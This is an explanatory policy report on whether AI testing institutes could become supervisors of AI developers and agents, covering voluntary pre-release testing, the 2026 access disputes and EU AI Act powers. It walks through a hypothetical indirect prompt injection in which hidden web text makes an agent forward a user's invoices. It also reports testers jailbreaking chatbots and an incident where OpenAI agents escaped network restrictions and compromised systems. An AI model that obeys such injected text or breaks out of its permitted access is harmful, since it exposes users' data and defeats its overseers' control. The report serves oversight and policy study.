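# Whether AI safety and security institutes could become supervisory authorities

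## What the institutes do and what a supervisor does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by late 2024 seven jurisdictions had one or a similar body. Some have since replaced "safety" in their names with "security" or "standards", so "AI institute" is the safer general label. Most of them rely on a company's consent to test its unreleased models, and they cannot compel it to hand over documents, make it change a product or punish it. Companies have begun to release AI systems that act on their users' behalf, and reports of developers losing control of such systems have raised the question of whether a body that tests models could also supervise the companies that develop them.

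A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the category changes as the technology advances. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, which describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as browsing, running code or making payments, with little human direction. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, refers to agents "capable of autonomous actions" in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The agent ecosystem consists of all deployed agents that interact,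 together with the models, platforms and tools they share. A fault in a shared part can affect every agent that relies on it.

Evaluation means testing a model or agent to measure its abilities, safeguards or behaviour. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four things to test: abilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and tendencies that might lead to loss of human control. Supervision is continuing oversight of named firms by a public body that can demand information and require changes. Enforcement is narrower and means imposing legal consequences, such as orders or fines, for breaking a duty. Supervision and enforcement can occur separately, since a bank supervisor may watch a bank for years without fining it and a court enforces the law against companies it has never watched.

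The US road-safety agency runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke published by ABC News. The AI institutes test AI systems but do not prescribe standards for them.

### How the institutes arose

The institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the Bletchley summit. The government wrote in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. Sharing information with the institute was to be voluntary.

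The US institute, inside NIST, and a Japanese one that opened in February 2024 followed the same pattern. Araujo and colleagues group the three as a "first wave" of technical bodies inside government without regulatory powers. They see the lack of powers as partly an advantage, because a small body of experts with no budgets to allocate and no rules to impose could move quickly and stay out of political fights. By contrast, the European Union's AI Office, which dates from early 2024, both evaluates general-purpose models and regulates the AI market. Governments can evidently combine the two jobs, but those in the first wave chose not to.

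In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which still describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US body has changed its name twice. NIST says it was re-established as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was already using that name on 12 October. The wording matches a late September executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the new term has the same statutory meaning as the old one for now.

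The center's latest change of name brought hardly any new work. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats, almost word for word, the one in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the earlier name change. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads evaluations of national security risks, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. Both lists also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an odd task for a body that might one day regulate, and neither includes enforcement.

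### What a supervisor has

Peter Wills gives the fullest short account of supervision for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In his account, supervision combines strong powers to gather information with discretionary authority to act on it. His model is the bank supervisor, who reads internal risk assessments, interviews employees at any level, looks at new products before they reach the market and requires changes when a pattern looks worrying. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which builds on Wills's work, warns that supervisors without a credible threat of punishment would be "well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure". Supervisors without information would do no better, because they could not tell when to use their authority.

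When applied to an actual institution, this account of supervision has five parts: a regulatory perimeter, powers to obtain information, continuing judgement about each firm, the power to require correction, and sanctions.

A supervisor's perimeter is the set of firms and activities over which it has authority. Firms inside it are supervised whether or not they agree, whereas an institute's partners joined voluntarily. Wills would start with the companies that develop the most capable systems, perhaps identified by the computing power they use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, would likewise exempt other AI companies from its heavier oversight. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers as companies, whatever their particular models or uses. All three perimeters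 are drawn around the firms that build the models. They would leave out a much smaller firm that rents a model from a large developer and adds a browser and a payment tool, though an agent in use may come from such a firm.

Information powers are legal powers to compel documents, answers or access to systems. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for a supervisory authority, includes powers to request information for an investigation, inspect sites, require audits and make companies report serious accidents. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* adds access to records of a model's intermediate reasoning, logs of its outputs and any other evidence the company's own safety team relies on. An institute can receive much of this under an agreement, but only what the agreement covers.

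A case from 2026 shows both the value and the limits of such powers. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. A duty to report serious accidents would not have led to a report in May, because nobody at the company yet knew there had been one. A supervisor with a right to see the logs might have asked about the traffic earlier, but it might also have missed its significance, as the engineers did.

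Supervisors form a continuing judgement of a firm by watching it over time. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such a team reads daily and weekly reports, meets managers regularly and learns which of the bank's explanations need checking. It mainly examines how the bank manages risk, but it looks into the underlying data when a question is important enough or when it suspects that the bank has misled it. The institutes, by contrast, test a company's model and learn about the company in the process. To become a supervisor, an institute would therefore have to hire people who can judge a company's management, in addition to those who can break its software.

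Bank supervision also has the clearest statement of the power to require correction. The Basel Committee's *Introduction to the Core Principles* (2024) presents international minimum standards for supervising banks, including the powers supervisors should have. Under the eleventh principle, as given in Better Regulation's *Principle 11* (2024), a supervisor acts "at an early stage" against unsafe practices, without having to wait for a loss, and chooses which tools to use. Wills describes a similar set of escalating measures for AI, from informal guidance through required modifications to delayed launches. An institute can give only informal guidance, because it cannot order anyone to follow its advice.

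Companies have reason to comply with a supervisor's milder measures because it can also impose sanctions. Besides fines, *Frontier AI Regulation* mentions publicly naming non-compliant developers and revoking a firm's licence where it needs one to reach the market. An institute can also hurt a company's reputation by publishing poor test results, but it cannot find that the company broke a rule, since it has no rules to apply.

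The UK institute already has something like two of the five, information and a degree of continuing judgement, both by the companies' consent. It says its work with AI companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their models and lets it support their decisions about safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

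### The price of discretion

Wills himself lists several drawbacks of supervision. Wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. Supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, especially when companies pay far better than the state. Firms may not know how to comply, and an overzealous supervisor can delay useful products. The confidential material that supervisors collect makes them a target for hackers. He also expects pressure to widen the scope of supervision over time, which would leave less attention for the worst risks.

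Wills thinks none of this defeats the case. He bases this on banking, aviation, nuclear power and other fields with a long record of supervision, but the comparison is weakest on measurement. Banks have Value at Risk, an estimate of how much they could lose, and nuclear plants have core damage frequency, an estimate of how often a reactor core would suffer damage. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that frontier AI has no agreed measure of safety, and treats the gap as a further reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That is a fair point, but a supervisor with no shared measure has only its own judgement to rely on, and a company would struggle to show that the judgement was arbitrary.

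*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article behind Wills's post, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can reach the objective, where the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He finds that supervision of frontier model developers meets all three conditions. It is much less certain that supervision could succeed for agents. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats supervision as affordable only if the number of firms is small, and counts three to six American companies at the frontier. Many more firms can build an agent on somebody else's model, and no government could assign a team to each. Some kind of tiering looks unavoidable, with close supervision for a few firms and lighter duties for the rest.

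### An example: instructions hidden in a web page

Suppose an institute tests a widely used agent that reads web pages, handles email and buys things for its users. The testers hide a line of text in a web page where human visitors would not see it. The line tells any agent that reads it to forward the user's recent invoices to an outside address, and the agent does so in a good share of trials. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's text as one stream of words, and does not reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

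The institute may not have needed permission to find this out, because the agent is on the market and testers can use it as customers do. The US center could likewise evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST describes as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. Closer testing, such as testing the agent with its safeguards removed, depends on an agreement with the company.

The institute can tell the developer about the flaw it has found. In the United States, CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in May 2026, allow for assessment after release and are meant to support "voluntary product improvements". A developer with a reputation to protect may well fix the flaw within days. The institute can also brief ministers and other agencies, turn its test into a tool for others, or write guidance on how agents should treat text from strangers.

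Suppose the developer replies that a fix would make the agent slower and will have to wait for the next version. The institute can ask how many users have lost data, whether criminals already use the trick, and whether the company's own staff had reported it months before, but the company can decline to answer. The institute's remaining option is to publicize the problem, but a detailed warning issued before the fix would also teach attackers the trick. Even that option is in doubt in the United States, where the center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

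A supervisor would start from the same test result and could compel the company to produce its logs and internal test reports, and its engineers to answer questions. If it learns that a safety team flagged the flaw in spring and a manager postponed the repair, officials who have followed the company for two years will know whether this is a lapse or a habit. They can also put the same questions to every other firm they supervise whose agents run on the same model, which matters because one weakness may be present in dozens of products.

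To get the problem corrected, the supervisor would probably phone the company first. If that fails, it orders the company to make the agent ask its user before sending a file or making a payment, and sets a deadline after which the email function must stay off until the company complies. If the company ignores the order, the supervisor can fine it or publish a finding of breach, and later withdraw its authorisation.

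The order cannot require a complete cure for hidden instructions if nobody knows one, and can only restrict what the agent does. The supervisor also needs someone to address the order to. The fault may lie in the model, in the software that connects it to the browser, or in how the two fit together. The model and the software may belong to different companies, and perhaps only one of them is inside the perimeter. If users have assembled the agent themselves from an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, no company operates it.

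## Testing by agreement and what happens when access is refused

The leading developers have mostly been willing to let the institutes test their unreleased models. But in 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withheld a model from the UK institute. The White House then asked American companies to let US agencies test new models first.

### How a voluntary test works

A test begins with an agreement between the developer and the government. The UK institute has voluntary agreements with the major developers and receives their models before release, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The US center announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. When CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had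 completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The developer also decides how much access testers get. They may get the model as customers will see it, with the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, or a version with those safeguards weakened or removed. CAISI says developers frequently provide the latter. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of government may take part.

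Tests with the safeguards on measure how hard those safeguards are to bypass. A New York Times report from May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes four experts at the UK institute asking a chatbot how to make an anthrax weapon. It refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

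Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it could do for someone who had found a way round them. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published its hardest test of this kind, Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator in charge of the research systems. The institute had planted no route for it to find. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that the test took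 five months to design, build and secure, and that the institute had expected it to stay difficult for some time.

The institute attached many caveats to the result. Nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' main password protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the company, which gave them a better starting position than the institute had intended. The result is good evidence that the models can solve hard technical problems on their own, but much weaker evidence that they could break into a company with a competent security team.

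When testers find a weakness, they report it privately to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's team of simulated attackers, told the New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The developer decides what counts as a sufficient fix and whether to launch the model before the fix is ready. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, so a model that has been through this process is not necessarily safe.

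The public sees only some test results. The UK institute keeps much of its research private and shares it with certain agencies and companies. The New York Times agreed to withhold the name of the chatbot that gave the anthrax instructions, so its users cannot know it was the one involved. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Zero Energy results came out about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the model on sale had stricter protections. The institute appears to have considerable choice over what it publishes, but it has a reason to be tactful because it needs the same companies to hand over their next models.

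### What each side gains

Early access gives the government a warning it can act on. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, British ministers cited the institute's test of it in the government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to review their risk assessments. Without early access, officials would have had to rely on the company's account or wait until the model was on sale.

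Developers who agree to testing have skilled people attack their models and report the results to them first. The UK institute has recruited from the intelligence agencies and technology companies, and Davies says that companies strengthen their systems with its help. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. A developer can also tell customers and politicians that a government body has examined its model, which is useful even when the results stay private.

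The institute cannot require access to a model by a certain date or delay a launch until it has finished testing. It also does not learn how companies train their most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that compulsory access would require legislation.

### The access dispute of 2026

In April Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared attackers would use the model to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave a preview version to selected partners. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

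Two months later the US government showed that it could cut off such access. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, the rules on which technologies may leave the country, to order Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company responded by suspending the models for every customer. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to The Next Web. Export specialists doubted that the order was lawful, since customers use these models remotely and nobody ships anything abroad. On 16 June a British minister assured the House of Lords, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the institute had had access to both models before their release.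 The assurance covered only testing done before the order.

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute access. The company's announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to widen access. A few weeks earlier, the institute had published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic's wording suggests that the limit came from its dealings with the US government rather than from that post.

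The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to Reuters, Anthropic had made clear to the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. If so, Anthropic had treated the institute like any other foreign customer, which is still a problem for a body whose work depends on privileged access. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had waited almost two months for an answer to its July request to meet the institute.

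People disagreed about how much one model's skipped tests mattered. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* countered that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before, so Anthropic's choice might be a single decision and not a policy. The article proposed using the next launch to judge which it was.

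The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the models launched that week. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that the request was justified because "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

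On that account, the United States was asking to test first. But if the American review ends on launch day, the British testers lose their chance to find flaws while the developer can still fix them in private. They can usually still test the public version as customers, but they could not do so with Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic was not offering the model outside the United States.

The companies could in principle have refused the request, but they had seen in June what the Commerce Department was prepared to do. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The British government played the matter down. It said in a statement, quoted by Bloomberg and carried in Business Standard, that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, but it did not say which models the institute had.

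On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, allowing developers to share unreleased models with the institute again. Reuters relayed the report, which the Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but had no immediate comment from the companies or Trump's representatives. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access.

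Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is limited evidence of a settlement, because the reported request had named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. Narayan also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra published in December are better evidence that access to OpenAI's models had resumed, because the institute had received a pre-launch version. The institute plans to put other companies' models through Zero Energy too, if those companies agree.

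The British government is still asking companies for access. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said that he had asked the companies to be transparent and was "offering the expertise" of the institute for evaluations, an offer that companies may decline.

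### The American arrangements

The US center also works by consent, although it does not face a foreign government's objections. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a wider voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on the model's abilities in cyberattack and defence. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

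The 30 days are a maximum, and the government has no right to any of them. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Under the order's terms, its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Any access is subject to confidentiality and non-disclosure conditions, which give the developer some protection against publication from the start.

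The order does not mention the US center, though the center may well carry out much of the testing. The order gives the most important judgement, which models are covered, to the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, who uses a classified set of tests. NIST's director appears only as the person through whom the other departments consult the Commerce Secretary. According to BGR, the May draft had left the Secretary out of the consultation.

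The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, and that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. For *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, CBS News could get no details of the framework from the White House. More than a month later, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished and that nobody was required to publish results or name the participating companies.

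Several groups objected to the secrecy. Organisations of the left and right jointly asked for the framework's release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's opinion piece *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that the government must hide details that would help attackers. It objects that the administration also hid the criteria, the companies covered and the identity of the trusted partners, which leaves people free to suspect that a model passed because its maker had friends in the White House.

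Secrecy also makes a refusal harder to notice. The British public learned within days that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, and members of Parliament could question its director. If a developer skipped the American review, outsiders might never find out, and the company's reputation would not suffer. Fear of that damage is the main reason a reluctant company takes part in a voluntary system.

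On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. It may improve how the companies check themselves, but it gives the US center no right to test anything. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force used stronger language, saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

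### Whose consent a test needs

A British test of an unreleased American model needs the developer's consent and, in effect, the US government's. The developer's consent covers one model at a time. For example, Anthropic's cooperation over the Mythos preview in April did not oblige it to hand over Mythos 5.1 in September. The US government need not formally approve a test, but it can stop one with an export order or perhaps, judging by what happened in September, with a request. The US center needs only the developer's consent to test an American model.

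Parliament could replace the developer's consent with a legal duty, though this might affect companies' willingness to do more than the law requires. It could not lift an American export order. If British law required a company to hand over a model and an American order barred it from sharing that model with foreigners, the company would have to break one of the two, unless the British duty applied only to models on sale in the United Kingdom. The company could then comply with both by not selling the model there, but the institute would still be unable to test it.

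## The legal powers needed to supervise AI agents

To make an institute a supervisor, a statute would have to require companies to do what they now do by agreement. The closest existing model is the European Union's AI Act, which already gives compulsory powers to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Office's powers over general-purpose models, the kind that drive most agents, became enforceable on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to add separate powers over finished AI systems. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

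An agent is a finished system in this sense because it combines a model with the software and tools it uses to act. Officials who can examine only the model may learn that hidden text can change its behavior, but not which permissions allow the agent to send a user's invoices to a stranger.

Supervisory powers are of little use without duties to enforce. Most of the Act's duties on AI systems apply only to a high-risk class, which includes software that sorts job applicants. The European Parliament and Council postponed those duties to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. An agent that shops and answers email would probably fall outside the class, so the AI Office could demand information about it but would have few duties to enforce against the company. A statute for agents would therefore need its own general duty, perhaps to take reasonable steps to keep an agent within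 the limits its user has set.

### Notification and registration

A supervisor first has to know whom it supervises. In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's guidance, so the notice can arrive before the launch. Wills proposes that the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. His supervisors would also examine models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when it lost control of its agents in 2026.

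*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes one licence for training runs above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and another for companies that build applications on a licensed model. These applications would be approved automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable. That test suits agents poorly, because access to a browser and a payment account greatly increases the damage a model can do without making it any cleverer.

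A duty to register agents could instead depend on what an agent can do, such as spend money or run code on other people's computers, and on how many people use it. Small companies would then have to register an agent only if it had such abilities and enough users. The register would miss agents that a company builds for its own staff unless the duty also covered internal use.

### Information and access

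Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to require a model's developer to supply the documents the Act obliges it to keep, and anything else needed to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can issue either a simple request, which a company may decline but must not answer misleadingly, or a formal decision, which the company must obey. It can also order companies to explain their systems, give access to them and retain data. The power to make companies keep their logs may be especially useful for supervising agents, because there is often no other record of what an agent did.

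AI Office inspectors may also enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if somebody obstructs them. Articles 91 to 93, which deal with models, contain no comparable power. The Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but inspectors can enter only premises inside the EU. A developer whose engineers all work in California must still answer written requests, but inspectors cannot enter the offices where those engineers work.

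An information power can also fail because the company that receives the demand does not have the information. A model's developer may hold a record of the model's text inputs and outputs, while the platform knows which tools the agent used and the business that deployed the agent knows what happened to the customer. Officials would need the power to question all three.

### Testing and expert review

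Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can compel access to a model and test it only to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. It must first consult the board of member state representatives.

Once the AI Office has a reason to test a model, it can ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show the company what the testers are doing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

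The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must judge their independence by considering shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best-qualified testers will have such contracts, since it is hard to learn how to test these models without working with the companies that make them. The contracts do not automatically disqualify a tester, but a developer can object to an appointment.

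Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets financial regulators demand information from a firm and commission an outside expert's report on it. The report can examine the firm's controls and management as well as its products. For a company that provides AI agents, the expert might look at how it grants permissions, how long it keeps logs and how it handles complaints. With a similar power, a small institute could supervise more companies than it could with its own staff alone.

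The Article 92 power covers models, so to test an agent, the AI Office would have to rely on its newer power to order access to a system. Testing before sale is compulsory only for high-risk systems that need an outside assessment. Among the sensitive uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems currently need one. For systems under its supervision, the AI Office must delegate these assessments to approved testing bodies, and the provider pays.

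### Incident reports

A company that sells a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision must report serious incidents to the office, which informs the relevant national authority. The Act separately requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents. The first duty does not cover agents that are not high-risk, and the second may not cover incidents in which the model worked as expected and the fault lay in the software around it.

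A statute for agents would do better to require incident reports from both the company that sells an agent and the business that uses it. The business will often notice the damage first, while the seller is better placed to find the cause. The reporting threshold also needs care, because an agent that loses one customer €40 has not caused a serious incident by most people's standards. The same fault would cost 50,000 customers €2 million in total, yet each business might see only a handful of cases. The statute could therefore require platforms to report patterns of small failures as well as single large ones.

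A supervisor can also learn from complaints. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies that build on somebody else's model can complain to the Commission if they think the model's developer has broken the Act. These companies work with the model every day and may find its faults before officials do, though they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

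### Orders and penalties

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are effectively orders, because under *Article 101* the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for deliberately or negligently ignoring one. The same maximum applies if the developer withholds information or refuses access for testing.

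The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-level risk. A flaw that exposes a few thousand people's invoices might not qualify. Withdrawing a model because of one faulty agent would also take it away from every other product that runs on it.

The AI Office can act more precisely on finished systems. If it finds that a company has broken the Act, it can order corrections by a deadline and charge up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also make a company's own proposals binding. A statute for agents could allow still narrower orders to switch off a single function.

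A faulty agent may go on doing damage while officials gather evidence. The Commission can order urgent interim measures against an AI model before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep the model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests a breach. A supervisor of agents would need the same power. It would also need a low threshold for brief, limited suspensions and a higher one for shutting down a whole product.

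### Confidentiality, sharing and appeal

Companies will be slow to hand over their secrets if they do not know where those will end up. The AI Office may use what it learns from investigating a system only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission needs a company's agreement to use information collected under its separate law on large online platforms for the purposes of the AI Act, and vice versa.

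Limits on sharing information between authorities protect companies, but they work poorly for AI agents because one incident can concern several authorities. If an agent leaks invoices, for example, a data protection authority, a payments regulator and the AI supervisor may all need to know about it. The statute would have to name the authorities that may receive information, say what they may use it for and hold them to the same confidentiality rules. Otherwise each authority would have to request the information from the company separately, and might get a different answer.

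Companies also need a way to challenge the supervisor. Before the Commission fines a model's developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge can check that it is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether it is necessary.

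These safeguards partly address the worry about officials' discretion, but they take time. A court may rule on an order long after the company has replaced the agent that prompted it. The company could still recover a fine, but the ruling would come too late to help if a mistaken order had kept a good product off the market, or to prevent harm if the supervisor had held back from acting.

### Who falls inside the perimeter

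Suppose the agent that forwarded its user's invoices belongs to a travel agency, which bought it from a platform. The platform built the agent on another company's model and added a browser tool from a fourth firm. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* sets out the Act's definitions alongside the AI Office's powers. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system for anything other than private purposes. Under these definitions, each party has a different supervisor, or none.

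| Party | Status under the AI Act | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Office |
| Platform selling an agent built on its own model | Provider of an AI system | AI Office, with exceptions such as financial institutions' systems in some uses |
| Platform selling an agent built on another company's model | Provider of an AI system | Usually a national authority |
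| Business using the agent | Deployer | National authority, unless it belongs to the same group as a provider under the AI Office |
| Supplier of a tool | Often none | Often nobody |
| Person running an open-weight model privately | None | Nobody |

The AI Office would normally supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's agent built on the same model. If the same hidden text manipulates both agents, both authorities may investigate the same weakness. The AI Office also supervises agents built into very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who made the model.

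The think tank interface identified problems with this division before the July amendments. Its paper *Building a centralised national AI authority* notes that national authorities must work with the AI Office when a high-risk system runs on another company's model, but have no clear guidance on joint investigations. It also found that only nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their authorities by early 2026, and that France planned to divide market surveillance among 14 bodies. Under the amendments, a national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a system under the office's supervision, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time if an agent is leaking data.

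Tool suppliers are harder to supervise. If a system is high-risk, its provider and the companies that supply its models, tools or other components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This helps the provider more than the supervisor, who still has to get the information from the provider. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of open-source general-purpose models are not. In the example, the requirement would cover the browser tool's supplier only if the travel agency's agent were high-risk.

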